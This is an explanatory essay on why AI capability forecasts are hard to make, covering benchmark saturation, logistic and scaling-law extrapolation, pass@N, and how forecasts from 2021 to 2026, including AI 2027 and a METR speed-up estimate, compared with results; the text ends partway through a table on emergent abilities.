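# Why AI progress is hard to extrapolate, and how much of the future can be read from systems that already exist

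## Two ways to judge what AI will be able to do

AI capability forecasting means predicting which tasks AI systems will be able to do, how well, and by when. Forecasters mostly use one of two methods. In extrapolation, they measure how fast something has improved and extend the trend. In stock-taking, they test what existing systems can do, including things the systems do only rarely or at great expense, and assume no new breakthrough.

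The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) extrapolates from a past trend. The length of software task that AI agents could finish had been doubling about every seven months, so if the trend held, agents would manage tasks of several days by 2030. Someone assessing what existing systems can do might instead give one model fifty attempts at each of a hundred unsolved mathematics problems and count the problems it solves at least once.

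The two methods rest on different assumptions. Extrapolating a trend means assuming that it will continue, though the forecaster doesn't have to know why it holds. Taking stock of existing systems means assuming that an ability seen in a test will in time become cheap, dependable or widely used, and this requires no trend.

People who review the field are cautious about how far ahead anyone can predict. Bengio and colleagues think the main inputs to AI (computing power, data and better algorithms) can keep growing exponentially until about 2030, yet they write that researchers "cannot reliably predict when specific capabilities will emerge". They consider four scenarios for 2030 plausible, ranging from no further progress to systems that match or surpass people at cognitive work. For the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reviewed forecasting methods in *Artificial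 General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. They rate trends in computing power and investment as robust signals and predictions of particular dates as weak ones, though by "robust" they mean consistent and independent, not proven accurate. They treat demonstrated abilities separately, as an alternative kind of evidence with its own measurement problems.

### From base model to test score

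Nearly all these systems begin as a base model, which is a neural network (a large web of adjustable numbers) that developers train only to predict the next piece of text. According to Bengio and colleagues, this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The total number of calculations is the model's training compute. For the models that use the most compute, it has grown about fivefold a year, and the largest training runs have probably passed 10^26 operations.

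A base model continues whatever text it receives, which makes it an awkward assistant, so developers train it further. They fine-tune it on chosen examples and use reinforcement learning, in which people or software score the model's attempts and training makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely. Many then add a scaffold, which is software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a procedure for working in steps.

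A model also uses computation when it answers questions. This inference compute grows when the model writes out a longer chain of reasoning or makes several attempts, and on hard mathematics and science questions the extra computation often produces better answers. A finished model's ability therefore depends on how much inference compute it uses. Bengio and colleagues note that a model's effective capabilities can improve after its initial development if it is given more computation. They also report that gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from further training and inference compute rather than from model size alone, so a forecast that extended the trend in model size would have captured a shrinking share of what caused those gains.

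Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. MMLU, one of the best known, appeared in 2020 with multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. According to Sarma and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-3 scored about 43% at the time, against roughly 90% for human experts, and GPT-4 reached 86.4% in 2023. After that, many frontier models (the most capable ones at a given date) scored in the high 80s, a few points apart. MMLU had become saturated, meaning that models scored so high that it no longer separated them.

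*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) makes that idea measurable. It divides the gap between the best and fifth-best scores on a benchmark by the expected measurement noise. The paper calls a benchmark saturated if the top models are statistically alike and close to the highest score the benchmark seems to allow. If they are alike at a low level, it calls this stagnation, which a new kind of model may end. Of 60 language benchmarks, 29 showed high or very high saturation. That count is less reliable than it looks, because it rests only on how closely the scores bunch together, and the noise is estimated as if a test of 10,000 questions had 100. When the researchers used the full number of questions, the ranking of benchmarks hardly changed (a correlation of 0.92), but only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation band.

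The mechanism is less in doubt than the count. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) explains that as models improve, the easy questions are the first to stop distinguishing between them, because every strong model gets them right. That leaves a shrinking set of hard questions to measure the differences. On SuperGLUE, a test of language understanding, models passed the human score within eighteen months. Researchers then build a harder test, and the cycle repeats.

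### Why a score should not be extended in a straight line

Benchmark scores are hard to extrapolate near the bottom of the scale as well as near the top, where they saturate. A percentage must stay between 0 and 100, but a straight-line trend can go past either limit. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, points out that a line drawn from models' very poor scores on a new kind of task might put success decades or even centuries away, although benchmark scores have repeatedly failed to move in straight lines.

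A better default is the logistic curve, which has the shape of a stretched S: flat near the bottom, steep in the middle, flat again near the top. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, use it to place models and benchmarks on one scale. Their formula is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how steeply the score climbs, which depends on how widely the tasks vary in difficulty. When C equals D, the score is 50%.

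The curve turns back into a straight line if we measure success in log-odds. The odds of success are the chance of succeeding divided by the chance of failing, p / (1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Rearranging the formula gives log-odds = α(C − D). So equal gains in capability add equal amounts to the log-odds, which means they multiply the odds by the same factor.

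Take a model whose score goes from 2% to 4%. Its odds go from 2/98 to 4/96, a factor of 2.04, and its log-odds rise from −3.89 to −3.18, a gain of 0.71. Here is that same step from other starting points:

| Score before | Odds before | Odds after (× 2.04) | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.0204 | 0.0417 | 4% |
| 10% | 0.111 | 0.227 | 18.5% |
| 50% | 1 | 2.04 | 67% |
| 90% | 9 | 18.4 | 95% |
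| 98% | 49 | 100 | 99% |

In this model, a rise of two percentage points near the bottom of the scale is as much progress as a rise of seventeen in the middle. Suppose a score rises from 2% to 4% in a year. A straight line through those two scores takes another 43 years to reach 90%, while the logistic curve takes seven and a half. Higher up, a straight line overestimates future scores. A line through MMLU scores of 43% in 2020 and 86.4% in 2023 reaches 100% about a year later, but actual scores bunched in the high 80s.

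A forecast can still be unreliable even with the right curve. If the benchmark in the example has 100 questions, the whole trend consists of two extra correct answers. Had the model got three right instead of four, the same arithmetic would put a score of 90% nearly fourteen years away, and with five right it would be about five and a half years away. Ho and colleagues have a similar problem with the newest benchmarks. Few models do well on them, so most of the data sit on the flat part of the curve, and Ho and colleagues suspect that their method overestimates how hard those benchmarks are.

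A curve fitted to test scores also needs a realistic floor and ceiling. Guessing gives about 25% on a four-choice test, and errors in the answer key can keep even a perfect model below 100%. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) fits several curves to the record scores over time. For GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, a logistic curve that levels off at 92% fits far better than a straight line. For MMLU, a logistic curve that levels off at 94% fits only slightly better. For HumanEval, a programming test, the best-fitting S-curve levels off at 104%, which is impossible. Scores provide little evidence of where they will level off until their growth has begun to slow.

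The logistic curve relates score to capability but doesn't include time. To predict a date from it, a forecaster must also assume that capability grows at a steady pace.

### Abilities that are partly there already

A standard test measures what a model does under one set of conditions, usually with a single attempt and a plain prompt. Stock-takers also look for abilities the test didn't show, which can be "already present" in three different senses.

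A model may have an ability that nobody has drawn out. Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do, through prompts, tools, extra attempts or light further training. Bengio and colleagues give the simple example of adding large numbers, where performance jumped once people prompted models to work step by step, although one might have expected it to improve gradually as models grew. *Confirmation bias* (2025) cites earlier research finding that fine-tuning and techniques applied at the time of use generally bring out more than direct questioning does. Fine-tuning can also teach a model the ability it appears to bring out, which makes it harder to tell whether the model already had it. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) offers operational definitions for separating elicitation from teaching, and some such distinction is needed to support a claim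 that a model had an ability before fine-tuning.

Models display other abilities only occasionally, or only at great expense. Researchers usually measure these with pass@N, the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in N attempts. Suppose a model makes four attempts at each of five problems. It solves one problem every time, two others once each, and the remaining two never. It succeeds in six of its twenty attempts, an average of 30%, but it solves three of the five problems at least once, so its pass@4 is 60%. The difference can get very large. If a model has a 2% chance of success on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in N attempts is 1 − 0.98^N, or 64% for fifty attempts and 87% for a hundred.

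Pass@N is easy to inflate. Random guessing on a four-choice question gives a pass@10 of 94%, so the measure is informative only where a lucky guess is unlikely. It also leaves out the work of picking the one good answer out of a hundred. That takes almost no effort for a computer program that passes or fails its tests, but it may be most of the work for a business plan. Where a checker exists, a system that rarely succeeds is already usable by anyone who can pay for enough attempts, and what remains to forecast is whether that cost will fall.

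Models also have abilities that they show reliably but few people use. Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it, when it enters widely used products, and when it measurably affects the economy. Productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. Software can spread much faster, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. Bengio and colleagues find both fast and slow adoption within AI: programmers took up coding assistants within one to four years of release, while medical systems that match human diagnosis in research settings often need another three to five years for approval, integration and training. Some writers call the gap between what models can do and what people do with them a capability overhang. It can close without better models, through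 changes such as approval, integration and training.

### What critics hold against each approach

Sarma and colleagues make the standard objection to extrapolation, which is that it assumes continuity and so cannot predict a breakthrough or a plateau. Ho and colleagues tested this on their own capability scale by asking what a forecaster would have predicted at the start of September 2024, a date they picked as about the worst possible one. Even then, the straight-line forecast for the following year was only slightly too low. The miss was probably due to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and arrived just then. When they used a computer to search the whole record for a change in slope, they found one in April 2024, with growth rising from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. However, the same procedure also reported an acceleration in 38% of simulated histories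 that contained none, which weakens this evidence.

A trend also becomes hard to extend when its benchmark saturates. Scores level off even if models are still improving, and the forecaster has to switch to a different test, whose points are not equivalent. Ho and colleagues built their common scale to get around this, linking 38 benchmarks through models tested on several of them. The scale assumes that a single number can describe a model's capabilities, which they admit is false. Scores also rise faster than the ability they are meant to measure when developers target the test or its questions turn up in the training data.

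Stock-taking can miss abilities that AI systems do not yet have. Testing today's models cannot reveal an ability that depends on a training method nobody has tried, which is why Erdil argues against anchoring long-range forecasts on present abilities. Tests can also miss what current systems are able to do. Bengio and colleagues warn that results depend so heavily on the prompt and the chosen examples that it is difficult to prove with high confidence that a system cannot do a given task. Tests can overstate ability as well, because systems that do well in controlled conditions often do worse in ordinary work, where instructions are incomplete and something as small as a pop-up advertisement can derail an agent.

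## Forecasts by people, scored against results from 2021 to 2026

Since 2021, several groups have collected forecasts of AI progress that give a number and a date, and enough of those dates have passed to compare the forecasts with what happened.

### Scores on MATH and MMLU

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, commissioned a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind. Between 60 and 70 people predicted the best score any AI system would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. They gave probability distributions, and Hypermind paid them according to their accuracy. Hypermind forecasters typically combine trends with base rates and expert views.

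One of the benchmarks was MATH, a set of problems from mathematics competitions with no answer options to choose from. The best model at the time solved 6.9% of them. The creators of MATH had found that accuracy rose very slowly with model size, and they thought substantial progress would need better algorithms. These were the forecasts for the first year:

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
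|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in video) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial (recognising images altered to fool the model) | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU results both fell outside the ranges that the forecasters had given a 90% chance. The forecasters had expected MATH scores to pass 50% in 2025, but models passed that score three years earlier.

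The size of the miss was partly due to luck. Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, attributes the jump on MATH from 7% to 50% to a single system, Minerva, whose score came out on the day the question closed. If the question had closed a day earlier, the forecast of 12.7% would have been slightly too high. But the original forecast for June 2023 was also far too low, at 21% against a record of 69.6% by then.

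Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record, about $2,500 for a separate forecast. Its members thought there was only about a one in four chance that MATH scores would be above 50% even in 2026. The other forecasters may not have been trying very hard, since their prizes averaged about $20 per question. The website also limited how wide a distribution they could enter, but Samotsvety had no such limit.

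Some forecasters adjusted quickly. In July 2022 Steinhardt registered his own forecasts of the MATH and MMLU results for June 2023. The results landed at the 41st and 66th percentiles of his distributions, respectively, both fairly close to the middle. By Steinhardt's reckoning, the crowd on Metaculus, another forecasting platform, did slightly better. Hypermind's forecasters missed badly on MMLU again. Two questions are too few to rank the forecasters with much confidence.

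A 2022 tournament on threats to humanity also included questions on MATH and MMLU. Its 169 participants included subject experts and superforecasters, who are generalists with a strong record of past predictions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 questions, out of 172, that have known answers. Superforecasters had given the MATH outcome a 9.3% probability and the MMLU outcome 7.2%, while experts had given them 21.4% and 25%. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

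The same people were too optimistic about climate technology, so they did not underrate new technology in general. The superforecasters' median forecast was that machines would remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the experts' was 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups failed to beat a simple algorithm that extended the current trend, or one that predicted no change. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it still showed no advantage over extending the trend.

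### Forecasts made in 2025

The institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, which questions the same people repeatedly over three years. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) includes answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The experts included computer scientists, economists, people in industry and researchers at think tanks.

In late 2025 the panel forecast scores on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

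One reader of that report pointed out that the test had only fifteen hard problems. When the panel answered, four models had each solved one, and together they had solved three different problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, including two that no model had solved before. The reader concluded that AI had improved less than the scores suggested. That seems right, but it also makes the 14% forecast look worse, because counting every problem that at least one model had already solved would have given a starting point of 20%.

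Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and joined the panel in August 2025, later scored a wider set of forecasts, including his own. The revenue figures here are annualised, meaning a company's recent monthly revenue multiplied by twelve. They come from Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, as do the others:

| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
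| LiveCodeBench Pro, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd; well above the average of each group) | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Revenue of all frontier AI companies, end of 2026 | $225 billion (Todd) | not yet due |

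The 53% score is higher than the Forecasting Research Institute's figure for roughly the same date. If both scores come from a set of fifteen problems, they correspond to eight and five correct answers. Either score is well above what the panel expected for a year later.

Todd finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, especially in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one in September 2026, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. The heads of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic. Todd suggests that a listener who took "in six months" to mean "in six to eighteen months"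 would have done well.

Of Todd's own formal forecasts, three fell within his stated ranges and two predicted much slower progress than occurred. One of the two reasons he gives is that in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often predicted something halfway between the old trend and the new one. Suppose a model scores 5% on a test, and its odds of success double each year on the old trend and quadruple on the new one. After two years, it would score 17% on the old trend and 46% on the new one. A forecast halfway between the two trends would be about 30%, which is sixteen points too low if the new trend holds.

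It seems harsh to call that a mistake. A forecaster had seen only a few months of faster progress and had good reason to doubt it. Even the test Ho and colleagues later used to date the acceleration was prone to false alarms. Todd's halfway forecasts would have looked wise if progress had slowed again.

The other reason was a mistake regardless of which trend held. Todd had been reading low scores on a linear scale, so a rise from 2% to 4% seemed to him like a rise from 10% to 12%. On a logarithmic scale, it is more like a rise from 10% to 20%. He says that he had corrected both habits by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts improved.

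### AI 2027 and forecasts that were too fast

The best-known forecast of fast AI progress is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published in April 2025. It follows AI development step by step until, during 2027, AI takes over AI research and progress speeds up dramatically. Daniel Kokotajlo worked at OpenAI until 2024. In 2021 he wrote a similar account of the years to 2026, which Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* calls garbled in places but basically reasonable as history. That verdict isn't neutral, because the blog belongs to Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*.

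The authors later said that 2027 was their single most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. A scenario that uses the most likely year when the median is later should run a bit ahead of events on average, even if its authors are well calibrated.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked how their AI 2027 scenario had done so far. The scenario predicted that scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best actual score was 74.5%, a rise about a fifth as large as predicted. To combine this result with those for their other predictions, they estimated how fast each quantity was moving compared with the scenario. Their main estimate in February 2026 was 65% of the scenario's pace, which means that a year's worth of events in the scenario was taking about eighteen months. By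 July, with more data, they put the pace at about 75%.

The headline figure depends on the averaging method. The team first grouped the predictions into categories, which gave results between 58% and 66%. A plain average of the individual predictions gave 75%, and the median was 84%. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, graded it again in August. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) puts the pace at 70–90%, but the team had dropped the older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, so the SWE-bench miss no longer counted. It's hard to say how much of the apparent catching up came from AI progress and how much from dropping those predictions.

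The scenario overestimated the pace of progress on benchmarks but underestimated revenue. Lifland and Kokotajlo report that OpenAI reached about $20 billion in annualised revenue in 2025, compared with $18 billion in the scenario. The gap then widened. Todd notes that the scenario projected $38 billion for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, was making about $65 billion.

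*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* attacked the methods of the forecasting model published with the scenario, and one of the model's co-authors accepted some of the criticisms and promised changes. The model gave December 2028 for an AI that could replace human programmers, but Eli Lifland, another co-author, had pushed his own median back to 2030 to allow for mistakes nobody had found yet.

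### The November 2026 revision

The team's dates moved a lot during 2026. In February, Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of coding was 2029, and Lifland's was in the early 2030s. By the spring, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median had moved to mid-2028, and Lifland's had moved by a similar amount.

In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed AI progress. They define this as AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Less than three months earlier, the most bullish of them had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They also put the chance of AI beating top experts at virtually all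 tasks before 2028 at 35–65%.

Their main reason was an investigation by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes it. METR spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic, with access to internal data and staff. It looked at an index that combines scores from many tests, most of them with clear goals and checkable results. Before October 2025 the index rose by about 15 points a year, and since then it has risen by about 29, or 1.9 times as fast. METR's 95% interval for this ratio is 1.5 to 2.8. Different assumptions about the difficulty of the test questions gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

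METR then guessed that AI itself was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up. Lifland and colleagues conclude from this that AI is making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would historically have been. If progress runs at 1.9 times the old rate, the increase is 0.9, and 80% of that is about 0.7, which is added to the original 1. The same calculation gives less than 1.1 for METR's lowest figure, which is almost no speed-up, and about 2.5 for its highest. METR also judged that a change in the growth of training compute could not account for the acceleration, but the public version of its report leaves out the evidence for that.

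The team fed these estimates into several methods. The simplest extended recent progress in "research taste" (skill at choosing good experiments) in a straight line, which gave a date in the second half of 2027 even if AI did not speed up research any further. Extending employees' reports of how much AI helps them gave mid-2028. The earliest date, February 2027, came from keeping only the runs of the team's existing model in which AI was already speeding up progress as much as METR's figures imply. Most of the methods rely on METR's estimate or on figures from Anthropic, so the rough agreement among these dates is weaker evidence than agreement among independent methods would be.

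Before the report came out, even the most aggressive version of the team's model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up this large by November 2026. The team takes this as evidence that its model was wrong, but could not settle on why. Error in the speed-up estimate might instead explain some of the surprise, since the estimate has a wide range and relies on a guess. Still, critics had thought this team's forecasts too fast, and the new information moved the team in the same direction as Todd's review had moved him.

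Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the team's change but thinks it went too far. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He also thinks people should have made much of this change months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their internal pace all along. He warns that when growth is exponential, small changes in the rate shift the dates a great deal, which matters here because the faster trend at Anthropic is only about a year old.

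### Whether the errors share a direction

Most of the forecasts that missed since 2021 underestimated progress. The exceptions include the forecasts for altered images in Steinhardt's contest and for SWE-bench Verified, and the scenario in *AI 2027*. Open Philanthropy cites a July 2021 analysis of 64 AI questions on Metaculus, which found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters before then had expected progress to be too fast.

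The underestimates are also less independent than they look, since a hundred missed questions might come from two or three missed events. Minerva and GPT-4 account for the big surprises on MATH and MMLU in 2022 and 2023. The misses of 2025 and 2026 followed the arrival of reasoning models in September 2024. A capability index from the research group Epoch AI has risen two to three times faster since then, according to Wiblin (2026), *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* Anyone who didn't foresee that acceleration would have guessed too low on mathematics, programming and revenue together.

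Another reason to expect underestimates on benchmark questions is that a record score can't fall. On MATH, where the record was 6.9%, forecasters predicted 12.7%, which could be at most about six points too high but as much as 87 points too low. The average miss in percentage points would therefore lean towards underestimation even if forecasters were too high as often as they were too low.

Scoring forecasts before they are due adds to this. If someone predicts 23% for the end of 2026 and a model scores 53% a year earlier, the forecast has already failed. A forecast that is too high can't be shown wrong until its date arrives. The forecasts people write about early will therefore tend to be the ones that were too low. Several of Todd's examples are like this, including the superforecasters' revenue figure, while his own $225 billion forecast, the one he thinks might turn out too high, is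 still open.

News can also influence which forecasts people go back to. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) describes how a burst of stories about AI proving theorems led its author to score ten predictions for 2026 five months early. The author thought the one about AI getting a paper into a top mathematics journal had clearly failed, but the result was less clear on a closer look.

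The choice of questions probably matters too. Questions about nearly solved benchmarks teach little, so people write forecasting questions about benchmarks where models still have room to improve, which are also the ones AI companies work hardest on. *AI 2027* predicted too high a score on SWE-bench Verified, which already stood at 72% at the time of the prediction.

The 2022 tournament is the best check on selection, because its organisers fixed the questions in advance and scored all those that had come due, including dull ones. The AI results still stand out. Superforecasters had given the four AI outcomes that the institute highlights an average probability of 9.7%, and experts had given them 24.6%. Because these are probabilities, the problem of scores that can only rise doesn't explain the results. People do seem to have underestimated AI progress on difficult tests between 2021 and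 2026. There is much weaker evidence of a lasting bias that would justify raising every future forecast.

### Test scores, revenue and the wider economy

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports on a survey of 421 people who made predictions for the end of 2025. The same people answered questions about many kinds of outcomes, so differences between forecasters can't explain why some outcomes were predicted better than others. The group was unusual in that half of them expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030.

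| Quantity | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning engineering; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
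| Americans who name technology as the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

Forecasters did fairly well on test scores. Benchmarks have a maximum score and their past results are public, and AI companies are trying to raise the scores, so there is a trend to extend and some reason to expect it to continue. Forecasters did worst on Cybench, where Epoch AI suspects that many of them didn't look at the trend. They reasoned that the tasks were hard, or that companies would avoid publishing high scores that might suggest their models were dangerous. On SWE-bench Verified, a new model raised the record to 71.7% around the time of the survey, and some people assumed that scores would rise quickly along the steep part of an S-shaped curve to nearly 90%.

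Revenue has no ceiling and it compounds, so a modest error in the growth rate becomes a large error in dollars. Many respondents said they expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but it grew about 4.8-fold. Part of the error came from the survey's starting figure, which was out of date. The true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But tripling that gives only $19.2 billion, so correcting the baseline would have removed less than a quarter of the error.

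What people will pay for can also change faster than the underlying ability. Wiblin dates one such change to late 2025, when models became reliable enough at each step of a long task that delegating the whole task was quicker than doing it. A forecaster could not have located that point from benchmark trends. Extending the revenue trend afterwards doesn't work either. Using several years of growth gives a figure that is too low, while the growth rate from a few months of 2026 would, as Wiblin points out, take Anthropic's revenue past the present GDP of the whole world in early 2028.

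Most forecasters expected AI to have no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and Todd says they were right. This was easy to get right because both move slowly, and predicting no change would have scored just as well, as it did in the 2022 tournament. Someone who expects AI to transform the economy in 2035 and someone who thinks it never will would both have predicted a fairly normal 2026.

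The longer forecasts therefore remain almost untested. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked the LEAP panel in April and May 2026 about AI that outperforms nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it comes this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. Strictly, the question was when most of the panel would agree that such AI existed. Comments on the institute's *Introducing LEAP* show that it had already revised its report of an earlier question after readers objected to how it had handled similar wording.

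Panellists have raised their ratings of how much AI will matter by 2040 since 2025. On a ten-point scale, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Older surveys of AI researchers show a similar shift. Sarma and colleagues report that the median date for human-level AI moved from 2061 in a survey published in 2018 to 2047 in one from 2023. They leave open whether researchers were responding to evidence or just continuing an old habit of placing human-level AI 15 to 25 years ahead.

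In the 2022 tournament, the correlations between participants' accuracy on short-term questions and their estimates of risks to humanity by 2100 were all close to zero, so short-term accuracy didn't show whose long-term views to trust.

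## Predicting a large model's abilities from smaller ones

Most of those forecasters had only published results to work from, but a company that trains AI models can also run experiments. It can train a series of small models cheaply, measure how they improve with size, and use the trend to predict the performance of a model so expensive that the company will train it only once.

### What a scaling law predicts

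A base model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Its loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69, and 10% gives 2.30. Researchers average the loss over a large body of text and report it in units called nats.

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that relates loss to the size of the model and the amount of data. According to Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, the most widely used form is

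L = L₀ + A / N^a + B / D^b

where L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and D is the number of tokens in the training data. Researchers fit the other five values. L₀ is the loss that would remain however large the model and its data became, because text is never perfectly predictable.

Training compute is roughly proportional to N times D. If developers split it optimally between N and D, every tenfold increase in compute shrinks the gap between the loss and L₀ by the same percentage. Suppose a model has a loss of 2.20, L₀ is 1.70, and each tenfold increase removes 30% of the gap. Three successive increases then bring the loss to 2.05, 1.95 and 1.87.

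These laws are hard to fit. The two most influential studies, from 2020 and 2022, reached different conclusions about how to divide compute between parameters and data, and as a result early language models had too little training data for their size. Lourie and colleagues attribute much of the difficulty at small scale to hyperparameters, the settings such as learning rate that developers choose before training. Small models are very sensitive to them. When the researchers tried only 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each model size, they couldn't fit a usable law. With 256 combinations, the law was accurate even for a model eight times larger than any they had used to fit it. For much larger models, laws fitted to different samples of runs gave diverging predictions, mainly because their estimates of L₀ varied widely.

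### From loss to particular tasks

Even a perfect forecast of loss isn't enough to predict which tasks a model will be able to do, because loss is an average over all kinds of text. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the answer to an arithmetic problem. If the probability the model gives to the correct answers rises from 1% to 90%, it has gone from very bad at arithmetic to good at it. Its loss on those tokens falls by 4.5 nats, but its average loss falls by only 0.00045 nats, which is too small to notice on the loss curve.

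Loss and ability are still closely connected. Lourie and colleagues rely on earlier research showing that models with the same loss have about the same abilities, even if their sizes and designs differ, as long as they were trained on the same data. A developer can therefore use loss to choose between two designs without knowing what either will be able to do. Predicting which abilities a model will have at a loss no model has yet reached is a separate problem.

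OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) is the best-known attempt to forecast a large model's performance from smaller ones. OpenAI fitted a scaling law to models that had used at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's training compute. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI used this law to forecast the model's final loss on a collection of the company's own code. The report shows that the forecast closely matched the actual loss.

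The company also forecast how often GPT-4 would solve problems in HumanEval, the programming test, using models with at most a thousandth of the compute. The formula was

average of −log(pass rate) = α / C^k

where C is training compute and α and k are fitted constants. OpenAI registered the forecasts before training finished. It had sorted the problems into six groups by difficulty, and the forecasts were accurate for most of them, though GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group.

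This was impressive, but OpenAI had left out the 15 hardest problems, because a pass rate near zero is difficult or impossible to estimate. Those are the problems on which a larger model is most likely to show an ability that smaller ones seem to lack.

Larger models had done worse than smaller ones on a task called hindsight neglect, but GPT-4 reversed the decline, so extending the trend would have predicted the wrong direction. The task tests whether a model can judge a bet by its expected value. For example, a bet with a 90% chance of losing $100 and a 10% chance of winning $50 loses $85 on average, so it is a bad bet even if the player happens to win. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the prompt first gives examples in which good bets win and bad bets lose, then asks about a bet where the result and the expected value disagree. The larger models before GPT-4 may have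 done worse because they were better at picking up the misleading pattern.

### The claim that abilities emerge suddenly

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of cases in which small models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did much better. They called an ability emergent if larger models have it but smaller ones don't, and concluded that nobody could predict such abilities by extrapolating from the smaller models.

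On a test of simple arithmetic, including three-digit addition, versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 13 billion parameters scored close to zero. Scores for Google's LaMDA models didn't jump until 68 billion parameters. Size alone therefore doesn't determine when an ability appears, and Wei and colleagues note that better training data might allow it to appear in smaller models.

If smaller models show no improvement on a task, a larger one may still succeed. The largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than guessing on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suggested that the model's design or training objective might be the reason. Google later trained PaLM, a model of the same general design with 540 billion parameters, and it scored well above chance.

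In the best-known reply, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that the scoring rule can create the jump. Suppose an answer takes ten steps and a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that the whole answer is right is p^10.

| Accuracy per step | Average number of steps right | Chance that all ten are right |
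|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
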